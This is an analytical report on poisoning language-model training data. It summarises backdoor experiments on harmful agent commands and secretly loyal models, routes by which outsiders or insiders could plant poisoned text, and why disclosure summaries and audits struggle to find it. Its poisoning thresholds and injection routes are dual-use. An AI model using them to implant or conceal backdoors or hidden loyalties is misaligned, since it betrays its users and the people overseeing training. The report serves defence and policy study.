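A year later, a team that included two of the same researchers tested whether poisoned pretraining data could lead an AI agent to issue a harmful command on its user's computer (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*). They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once.

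When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, or about 500,000 short documents, the largest model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was text that might occur naturally in a user's request, and on 10.5% if the trigger was made of rare characters. On a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%, respectively. How the team wrote the documents also made a large difference.

Post-training did little to remove the backdoor. The backdoor was much weaker before fine-tuning, when the model had not yet learned to act as an agent, so a test right after pretraining could have missed it. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

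With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% for every combination of model size and trigger that the team tried. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4% on the main test. These were single runs, and comparing document counts with the earlier study is not quite fair, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens. It would take about 2,100 of them to match the earlier study's 420,000 tokens. But even 2,500 documents, which exceed that total, barely produced this behaviour, while the earlier study's smaller amount reliably produced gibberish.

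At a 0.1% share, success with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle model and 92.7% in the largest. This suggests that larger models are better at retaining a rare association. It does not show whether success depends on the count or the percentage of poisoned examples, because all three sizes trained on the same amount of poisoned and clean data. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

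### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, so researchers can more freely vary the number of clean and poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. For Llama, they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack succeeded.

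*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar test on adapters, small sets of weights added to an existing model. The 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to take an additional, harmful action on cue, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. They found no steady trend between the percentage of poisoned examples and success.

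Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples but different random seeds had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. An investigator who trained one model on a suspect dataset and saw nothing wrong could not conclude that the data was safe.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in several settings that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In one, they fine-tuned models on examples in which a user called Michael received outdated bird names. After training on only 600 such examples, one model took on a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. When the team added 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%, while the persona remained rare in answers to anyone else.

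The researchers think this happens because the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the request for a bird always occur together, so either could explain the old-fashioned answers, and training tends to link those answers to the request. The clean examples contain the same request with ordinary answers, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

Implanting the persona still took a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a second model, 600 produced the persona 77.3% of the time, but 100 in a dataset of the same total size produced it 7.7% of the time.

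Auditors need to know what else was in the dataset, because a test model trained only on the suspicious examples might show almost no effect. They also have reason to inspect an approved batch again when it is combined with different data.

### How outsiders can get text into web data

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An outsider would first have to get it there, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than the number of documents.

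*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) shows that attackers can poison datasets collected from the web by exploiting two weaknesses. First, some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and the content at those addresses can change after someone compiles the list and before a developer downloads the pages. Second, anyone can edit Wikipedia, and its official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time a malicious edit to enter a snapshot before volunteers reverse it. The paper estimates that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

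If the list of addresses included a hash for each page, a developer could detect that a page had changed. A hash would not help against an edit already in the snapshot, because the downloaded text would match the hash.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at ordinary websites where visitors can leave comments. They posted nothing on live sites. Instead, they inserted text into stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through the tools that prepared data for Olmo 3. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page would reach the training data by multiplying three figures:

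- 3.4% of pages had comments;
- 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software converted the page to plain text;
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality.

The estimated success rate is about 0.13%, so placing 250 comments would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think automated posting could cover that many.

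This may be harder in practice. Many sites have defences against automated posting that a stored copy of the page doesn't show, and other developers may filter more strictly. The inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain about a thirtieth as much text as the 250 documents in the original study. Some developers also use AI models to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the kind of poison that makes a model produce gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

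Outsiders' text does sometimes reach real models, as Pliny the Liberator's did in the case of DeepSeek R1.

### Does the count carry over to secret loyalties?

Among the pretraining experiments, the behaviour closest to loyalty is a preference for one company. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a pro-Boeing statement than to the same statement with the names swapped.

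In the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised this rate from 52.5% to 63.7%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the model's rate was only 2.3 percentage points above a clean model's. Larger models also kept less of the effect. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the smallest model retained about 40% of its shift after fine-tuning, while the two largest retained less than 15%.

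This is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for harmful commands. One possible reason is that clean data contains a lot about Boeing and Airbus, which competes with the poison, but nothing about how to respond to an obscure trigger. If so, a loyalty that operates only in unusual circumstances might survive post-training better than a general bias.

Three of the pretraining studies included a run with roughly half a million poisoned tokens, which allows a rough comparison between behaviours.

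| Study | Behaviour | Parameters | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion | 420,000 | Reliable after pretraining; no test after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a trigger | 4 billion | about 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts after post-training |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | 1.3 billion | about 520,000 | Up 11.2 points after pretraining, 2.3 after fine-tuning |

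Although the models and measures differ, the amount of poisoned data needed depends heavily on the behaviour. Fine-tuning experiments suggest the same. The narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built took a training set of about 60,000 conversations, while a fixed trigger took fewer than 1,000 samples in the same set-up.

The 2025 study claimed that adding clean data does little to protect a model, and that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to implant a behaviour. The first claim has held up fairly well, including for the narrow loyalty, which survived when Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison to about 3% of the data. It does not always hold, though. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made a model covertly favour a chosen target, but their success depended on the poisoned share of the data. The second claim has held only for very simple behaviours.

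A broad loyalty, where the model works out how to help its principal, may need more examples than a narrow one. But larger models have often needed fewer examples to learn a backdoor, and a capable model might generalise from a modest number. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data can implant any more flexible behaviour as durably as it implants a fixed string.

If a loyalty does need tens of thousands of examples, outsiders will find it much harder to implant. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, getting 60,000 comments into a dataset would take about 46 million attempts. An insider who can add files to the post-training data would not need all those attempts, although a set that large would give an auditor many more chances to notice it.

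## Could a published summary expose poisoned data?

A published summary has almost no chance of exposing poisoned data by itself, because its categories are far too broad to reveal a few hundred documents. It is more useful once investigators suspect a dataset, a supplier or an older model, because they can use it to decide which other models to examine. It also commits the developer to claims that somebody may later prove false.

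### How small the poison is

The 250 documents that implanted a gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues came to about 420,000 tokens. Suppose the same documents were in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of K2-Horizon's pretraining data. For the EU template, the arithmetic is:

- Poisoned share: 420,000 ÷ 15 trillion = 0.0000028%, or one token in about 36 million
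- Distance to the nearest size band: 15 trillion − 10 trillion = 5 trillion tokens, about 12 million times the poison
- Size at which the developer must name a public dataset, if its public text datasets total 10 trillion tokens: 300 billion tokens, about 700,000 times the poison

A loyalty would probably take more poisoned data than this, but the amount could be far larger and still not have to be named in the summary. Lamerton and Roger used 60,000 conversations to build a narrow loyalty. If each ran to 1,000 tokens, the whole set would be one five-thousandth of the size at which a public dataset must be named. Even the 0.1% poisoned share that Hu and colleagues used to implant harmful commands would be only a twentieth of that size.

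More exact figures would not expose poisoned data. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed that developers publish precise figures for the size and composition of their datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for settling for broad ranges. But a reader who learned that a corpus held 15,000,000,420,000 tokens would have no reason to suspect that 420,000 of them were poisoned.

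### The EU template, field by field

Suppose a developer fills in the EU form once for a clean corpus and once for the same corpus with the 250 poisoned documents added. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which reached the EU market on 3 September 2026, shows what the entries look like for a leading model. The last column assumes OpenAI would not know about the poison.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra's entry | Would the poison change it? |
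|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | No |
| Latest collection date | 6 August 2026, for "some data" | Only if a poisoned document arrived last |
| Languages | Multilingual, with strong English coverage | No |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | No |
| Other public datasets | A general description | No |
| Licensed data | "Other", with a note on partnerships | No |
| Other private datasets | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | No |
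| Scraped data | GPTBot (OpenAI's crawler), the period, kinds of site | No |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex | No |
| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | Only if another model on the market wrote it |
| Other sources | Data from OpenAI, its vendors and professionals | No |
| Copyright and illegal content | Opt-outs and filters | No |

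A single document can change a yes-or-no answer only if the answer would otherwise be no. Bria AI reported that it trained only on licensed data, so one poisoned web page in its corpus would make its summary false. OpenAI uses almost every kind of source, so one more page would change none of its answers. It gives a plain "no" only when asked whether it trained on users' interactions with the model. That answer is hard to interpret because, in the next one, OpenAI says it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex.

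Some poisoned models may have no published summary. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, a separate model that screens what a chatbot receives and writes. The EU duty covers general-purpose models, so a developer could probably deploy such a classifier without publishing anything about its training data.

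### Would the list of domains name the source?

The list of scraped domains is the part of the template most likely to identify the source of poisoned data. Whether a poisoned site would make the top 10% depends on how web text is distributed across domains, and available studies suggest that it is spread very thinly. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined C4, a cleaned collection of pages from Common Crawl, and found that the most common domain made up less than 0.05% of it.

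A site therefore may not have to be large to be listed. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4 contained 33.9 million tokens from US military sites, spread over 58,394 pages, or about 580 tokens a page. At that rate, 420,000 tokens would fill more than 700 pages. Most personal and small-business sites have fewer pages than that, so a single site holding all the poison could plausibly make the list. If the poison were spread over many sites, each site's place on the list would depend almost entirely on its other content.

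Listing a site does not show what it contains, so readers could not use the list to tell the poisoned site from the thousands of others. *Organize the Web* (2025) points out that developers often report adding selected sites such as Wikipedia, but that these additions are small and reveal little about the mass of text from Common Crawl.

Many of the largest domains also carry text by very many authors. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr, where anyone can open a blog, among the top domains in its web dataset. *Dolma* (2024) documents an open dataset of three trillion tokens whose largest source is patents.google.com. The EU form gives only main domains, so it would list that source as google.com, together with everything else Google hosts there. A comment under a newspaper article would likewise appear under the newspaper's domain.

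According to Banerjee and Aarne, Pliny the Liberator's text reached DeepSeek R1 through GitHub, where millions of programmers store code. A list of training-data domains would have included "github.com", but so would the list of nearly any developer that scrapes code.

So far, the summaries haven't given readers even these names. A research group in Dublin had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). None of them said which websites the developer had crawled. GPT-6 Astra's summary, published a month later, gives only kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources". Some of these omissions may be due to uncertainty about the rule, since MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports that the scope of the 10% requirement was unclear.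 But the template calls for a list of names, so a description of categories doesn't satisfy it.

### California's twelve items

AB 2013 would do no better on the same test. Developers can give the number of data points as a range, so adding 250 documents to billions would not affect it. Nor would those documents change a large developer's answers on copyright, personal information, purchases and synthetic data, which are already yes or "may include". Crowell & Moring note that even a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" might satisfy the law. That phrase would be true whether or not the corpus was poisoned.

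Three of the items could in principle bear on poisoning. One is a description of how the datasets further the system's intended purpose. Part of a poisoned dataset furthers someone else's purpose, but a developer can't report that about poison it hasn't found. Another item covers any cleaning of the data and the developer's reasons for it, so a developer that removed suspicious documents could mention that there. Readers would then learn only about the poison the developer had caught.

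The third, which has no counterpart in the EU template, asks when the developer first used the datasets. If the developer gave a date for each dataset, and a model began behaving strangely after a particular update, investigators could focus on the data that was new at the time. The early statements from OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow this because they don't name any datasets.

### What a summary can tell an investigator

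Summaries become more useful once investigators learn that an attacker tampered with a public dataset. They can then check which summaries name the dataset to find models that may have been trained on it. A small developer may name all of its main datasets, which makes its models fairly easy to trace.

The name of a web-text dataset is often not enough to identify the data a developer used. Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated versions, and the AI Accountability Lab found that most developers who say they used it don't say which version. The archive is free, so anyone who knew the version could search the pages the developer started from, though not the smaller set left after filtering. A version number would probably help an investigator more than the rest of the form.

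Suppliers of private data are much harder to trace. Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply developers with fine-tuning data. GPT-6 Astra's summary says that OpenAI used training data created by its vendors and other data obtained from third parties, but names none of them. If one of these companies were found to employ an infiltrator, the public could not tell from the summaries which models had used its data.

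The field for synthetic data can reveal which models generated a new model's training data. OpenAI says that it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that a model's traits can pass to another model through the data it generates, even after filtering. So if auditors later found a hidden loyalty in GPT-5.5, they would know to examine GPT-6 Astra as well.

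But the record is incomplete. OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models that it does not name. And "GPT-5.6" could refer to more than one model, since the AI Accountability Lab lists GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, of which only Luna had a summary in early August.

A summary can also give collection dates, which might rule out a suspected source. According to GPT-6 Astra's summary, OpenAI crawled websites until May 2026. If that is true, text that first appeared online in June could not have reached the model through OpenAI's own crawler, though it could have come from a partner or a public dataset. The overall cut-off is less useful because OpenAI says only that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August 2026, which doesn't strictly exclude data collected later.

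Maynard argues in *EU AI Act training transparency* that a single summary reveals little by design, and that any value comes from comparing summaries. For poisoning, the most useful comparison would be between models that misbehave in the same way. If three models favoured the same company and their summaries had one unusual dataset in common, investigators could start with that dataset. The comparison would not help if the summaries had only Common Crawl in common.

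### Claims that someone could prove false

A summary also puts the developer's account on record. The European Commission will not check that account against the training data, but people such as current and former employees, website owners, and litigants who obtain internal documents through a court may have evidence about it. They can use that evidence to challenge a summary only if the summary makes a claim specific enough for the evidence to contradict.

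GPT-6 Astra's summary makes a few such claims. OpenAI states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. An engineer who worked on the model could tell whether that is true. If it were false, the model could have inherited a hidden loyalty from its predecessor. OpenAI also says that its crawler is designed to obey websites' instructions not to collect their text, and website owners can check this against their server logs.

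The public can sometimes check one statement against another. According to GPT-6 Astra's summary, crawling began around March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Popular AI reported that the company's California statement gives around 2018 as the start of data collection. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the earlier date referring to pages that somebody else archived, although the template has a different heading for such archives. A regulator could now ask OpenAI to explain the discrepancy.

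Vague wording removes this possibility. The AI Accountability Lab objects to wording such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, because readers cannot tell whether the company used it. The lab also points to Reddit's 2025 lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic of scraping users' comments. Anthropic's summaries do not say which domains it scraped. If they had listed the domains, a court could have checked the list for reddit.com and compared it with Anthropic's records.

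The same reasoning applies to the yes-or-no answers and exact figures. An exact token count for each dataset would not reveal poison to an outside reader, but an employee who knew of an extra file might be able to show the count was wrong.

### What honest and dishonest developers would publish

When an outsider poisons an honest developer's data, the developer's summary omits the poison because the developer doesn't know about it. Stricter penalties for false statements wouldn't change this. The summary may still name the platform or dataset that carried the poison, but that helps only if someone finds the poison by other means. Even that information is missing in the DeepSeek case, as the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

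An insider who plants data puts the company's honest staff in the same position. Compiling the summary might help a little, since somebody has to ask each team what data it used and might find a file that nobody can account for. But a company can fill in the template from much coarser records, without opening any files, because it needs to know roughly how much text it has and what kinds of private data it bought.

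If the company's leaders planted the loyalty, they can leave the data out of the summary, or they may be able to describe it truthfully in terms too broad to reveal it. OpenAI's summary says that specialised models may generate examples for "instruction following, reasoning, coding, multimodal understanding, safety, and evaluation". There is no sign that OpenAI has done anything improper, but if a developer used an internal model to write 60,000 conversations that taught a loyalty, a sentence this broad would cover them. An employee who knew about the conversations could not prove the summary false.

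### Were the laws meant for this?

A defender of these laws could fairly say that they weren't written to catch poisoned data. Open Future says its list of the interests at stake shaped the EU template, and that list leaves out security. In California, the bill's main sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to judge whether they had confidence in an AI system, according to *AB 2013*, a note by the law firm Perkins Coie. A summary can serve these purposes well without revealing anything about a backdoor.

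Early enforcement has followed the same priorities. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted those that had not published a summary. The EU also sent security questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said these were mainly about preventing people or AI systems from stealing a model. She did not mention tampering with training data, though some defences against theft, such as controlling who can access the company's systems, also help protect against tampering.

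Even coarse disclosure could have some deterrent effect on a company that wants its model to quietly favour its own products, since a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover might exceed what the bias would earn. This effect is limited because the AI Office would probably learn of a false summary only through a leak or a lawsuit. Disclosure can't deter outsiders or rogue employees, because they don't sign the summary, and an executive who hoped to use a secretly loyal model to seize power would have little reason to fear a fine.

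Coarse disclosure could more plausibly help narrow a search. If investigators suspected one group of websites, and that group supplied as much text as the military sites did to C4, they would have 34 million tokens to examine instead of 15 trillion, a reduction by a factor of more than 400,000. They would still need copies of the pages and a reason from outside the summary to suspect those sites. They would also need to know that the developer had scraped them, which no summary had revealed by August 2026.

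## If auditors had the whole dataset, could they find the poison?

Auditors who held every training document could find poison quickly if they already had a lead, such as a trigger phrase or a copy of one poisoned document. Without a lead, they would have to judge documents one at a time, and if 250 documents in ten billion were poisoned, false alarms would far outnumber them. Post-training data is much easier to audit because there is much less of it.

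Auditors would need other means to confirm that the developer handed over the data it really used. If it did, they could examine the data in four main ways.

| Method | What the auditor needs beforehand | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-string search | A phrase from the poison or from the model's output | Every document that contains the phrase |
| Search by meaning | An example or a description of the poison | The documents most like it |
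| Review by a language model | An idea of what would count as suspicious | A score for each document |
| Tracing a behaviour to its source | An example of the bad behaviour, and usually the model's weights | Documents ranked by their estimated influence |

### Searching for exact phrases

Scanning trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. The simplest kind is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Passages that begin with the same phrase end up next to one another in the list, so the software can find them in a few steps even in a huge corpus.

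A suffix array can take up several times as much storage as the text itself. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index, of a kind common in DNA analysis, that needs only 44% as much storage as the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 terabytes, would take 19 hours on 1,500 machines. Their tool counted occurrences of short phrases in less than half a second, and of 1,000-character phrases in 25 seconds or less.

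An auditor who knew the trigger from Souly and colleagues' experiments could retrieve all 250 poisoned documents in one search. Xu and colleagues also index each document's metadata, so an auditor who suspected a website could look up its pages if the dataset recorded their URLs.

An auditor with no phrase to search for would get much less from the tool. Listing every phrase that occurs a few hundred times probably wouldn't help, because web text is full of repeated menus, licence notices and quotations. The list of possible principals for a secret loyalty is a better starting point, since an auditor could search for each name. But a head of government's name appears on a vast number of ordinary pages, and the auditor would have to find the planted pages among them.

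*OLMoTrace* starts from the model's output instead. The tool finds the longest passages in a response that also occur word for word in the training data, keeps those with the rarest wording, and shows up to ten documents for each. Comparing a typical response with OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. An auditor can use the tool without knowing the trigger, but only after seeing the model misbehave.

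The tool's makers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the output. GPT-4o rated the first document displayed at an average of 1.82 on a relevance scale from 0 to 3. Small changes in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. If a backdoor makes a model write random gibberish, the output may not match any training document.

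### Searching by meaning, and the LAION-5B case

Searching by meaning can find documents that share no wording with the auditor's example. A separate model converts each document or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to items with similar content. The software then returns the items whose embeddings are closest to the example's. It also returns clean items on the same subject, so it narrows the search but doesn't determine which items are poisoned.

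Investigators used this method, among others, to find images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to 5.8 billion web images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German non-profit that made the dataset, had filtered it for abuse material before release. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports that investigators still found many hundreds of known abuse images, without LAION's help.

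Thiel's team at Stanford relied mainly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. At the service's default limit of about five queries a second, checking the full dataset would have taken about 37 years. The team therefore started with the images most likely to match, based on their captions and LAION's scores for explicit content. Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel about the work in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

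MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that checks on one segment of the dataset produced 27 matches. The team then searched for images with similar embeddings, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to run through PhotoDNA. They also compared exact hashes with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and used a classifier to find abuse images that were not on any list. The researchers did not view the images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. A Canadian child-protection charity with the legal authority to view them confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports a total of 3,226 suspected images, of which outside parties confirmed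 1,008.

LAION withdrew the dataset and checked it against 16.2 million hashes from child-protection organisations. LAION (2024) reports that the check found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008, though many of the other links were probably dead. LAION concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough and that dataset makers should also use these organisations' hash lists.

The confirmed images made up 0.000017% of LAION-5B, about a tenth of the poisoned share of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. Outsiders can therefore find very rare items, at least when the data is open and someone has already catalogued what they are looking for. Thiel told Hendrix that the analysis was possible only because LAION-5B was open, and he suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees.

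The catalogue mattered just as much. The same charity, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, later examined NudeNet, a set of about 700,000 images used to train nudity detectors, and found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful images of minors. It did not search for abuse material it had never seen before, according to its announcement, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. An auditor looking for a new backdoor has no such catalogue. After an attack came to light, investigators who recovered the poisoned documents could create one by sharing their hashes or text, and any developer with an indexed corpus could then check for copies within minutes.

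A match is less useful if nobody knows where it came from. Amazon scanned its training data for known abuse images in 2025 and sent most of the more than one million AI-related reports that NCMEC received that year, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon had chosen a loose matching threshold, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives". It also had no details of where the material came from, and NCMEC said it could do nothing with the reports. Auditors who found a poisoned document would face the same problem without provenance records. With such records, they could examine everything else from the same source.

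### Tracing a behaviour back to training documents

If a model has already misbehaved, an auditor can try to work out which documents taught it to. The ideal test would be to remove one document, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changed. Nobody could afford to do that for ten billion documents, so researchers estimate the answer with influence functions:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

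Here z is a training document, z′ is an example of the behaviour, and L is the model's prediction error. The gradient ∇L gives how much that error changes as each weight changes, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. A document scores high if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that makes the behaviour more likely.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions give high scores to the right documents. They trained one model on data that included sentences with a certain property, such as a rare grammatical construction or a particular fact, and another on the same data with all those sentences removed. After confirming that only the first model had learned the property, they checked whether influence functions identified the sentences responsible. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average,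 but they did not always contain the construction or fact.

Although these models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, the team scored only a sample of about five million sentences because scoring the full corpus would have taken too much compute. They also cite earlier tests on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

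Poisoning may be an especially hard case. If a model learned a behaviour from 500 poisoned documents but would have learned it just as well from 250, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each might get a low score. Sindlinger and colleagues note that methods based on removing single documents tend to miss the effects of groups of documents.

Tracing has worked much better on small fine-tuning sets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. The usual gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar, but a method that also used the model's internal representations identified poisoned examples with almost 100% precision. However, the researchers started with a prompt that triggered the backdoor, and an auditor who had such a prompt would already have solved much of the problem.

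### Sampling ten billion documents

An auditor without any lead could read a random sample. Suppose 250 of ten billion documents are poisoned. The chance that a sample of n documents includes at least one of them is approximately

1 − exp(−250n ÷ 10,000,000,000).

| Documents sampled | Chance of including any poison | Poisoned documents expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00025% | 0.0000025 |
| 1 million | 2.5% | 0.025 |
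| 28 million | 50% | 0.7 |
| 120 million | 95% | 3 |
| 184 million | 99% | 4.6 |

A person who spent one second on each document would need nearly four years to get through a sample of 120 million documents. The sample would also contain only about three poisoned documents, probably too few for anyone to notice a repeated pattern, so the auditor would have to recognise one of them as suspicious on its own.

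### Reading everything

A language model could read the whole corpus instead. Ten billion documents would contain 15 trillion tokens at 1,500 tokens each, which is about the average for OLMo 2. Lamerton and Roger reviewed training data with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic launched at $1 per million tokens read. Some small models have cost about a tenth as much, and prices change quickly, so the table uses both prices.

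| Task | At $0.10 per million tokens | At $1 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of 120 million documents | $18,000 | $180,000 |
| Read all ten billion documents | $1.5 million | $15 million |

These figures leave out the cost of the model's output. A 50-token reason for every score would add $2.5 million at Haiku 4.5's launch price of $5 per million output tokens. An auditor could avoid most of this cost by asking for reasons only when a document looked suspicious. A large developer could afford to have the model read the full dataset, but an academic group or a small regulator might not be able to.

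The bigger difficulty comes afterwards. Suppose the reviewer catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones:

- False alarms: 10 billion × 0.1% = 10 million
- Real alarms: 250
- Share of alarms that are real: about 1 in 40,000

Reading only a sample doesn't improve the ratio of real to false alarms, since a sample of 120 million documents would produce about three real alarms and 120,000 false ones. For at least half the alarms to be real, the reviewer could wrongly flag at most one clean document in 40 million.

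If people spent a minute on each of the ten million alarms, the review would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work for one person, and would cost $8.3 million at $50 an hour. A stronger model could reread the alarms, about 15 billion tokens, for $150,000 at $10 per million tokens.

But to cut the false alarms to 250, the stronger model would have to clear all but one in 40,000 of the clean documents that the first model flagged. Many of these would be odd despite being clean, such as spam, propaganda, garbled text and violent fiction.

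The same unusual documents tend to mislead different tests, so adding tests removes fewer false alarms than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. If they were unrelated, a second test with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate would reduce ten million false alarms to 10,000, and a third would leave about ten. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-and-text data that combines several signs of poisoning. It removed 5% to 10% of the data from clean single-source collections and 20% from a clean mixture of sources. Some of the clean examples it removed had ranked as suspicious on several signs at once.

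A developer that screens data before training has an easier job than an auditor who has to say whether an attack took place. The auditor must work out which flagged documents are poisoned, while the developer can delete them all and lose only 0.1% of its corpus in this example. The developer could also miss some of the poison without harm if too little remained to implant the behaviour.

### How well do reviewers recognise poison?

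It is generous to assume that a reviewer would catch every poisoned document. Lamerton and Roger ran the most relevant test. They mixed poisoned conversations from the data used to train their narrowly loyal models with real users' chats in three different proportions, and took 100 conversations at random from each mixture. They then asked Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each conversation would be as training data, from 1 to 5, without telling it anything about secret loyalties.

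The table shows how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from these counts using the Wilson method, as the researchers do for their other results.

| Poisoned share of the mixture | Top-rated conversations | Poisoned among them | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 36% to 92% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
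| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 6% to 79% |

The fall from 71% to 33% is expected as poison becomes rarer, but the counts are so small that the true figures could be very different. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for their data, because some of the poisoned conversations show an assistant encouraging a user to take extreme action for a politician.

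Precision doesn't measure how much poison the reviewer missed. On average, the three samples would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, and only 5, 3 and 1 got the top rating. So the model probably gave more than half of the poisoned conversations a lower rating, perhaps because some looked fairly ordinary.

In each sample, two clean conversations also got the top rating, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Web pages differ from chats, so the rate on pretraining data might be higher or lower. At 2%, a review of ten billion documents would raise 200 million false alarms, twenty times as many as in the example above.

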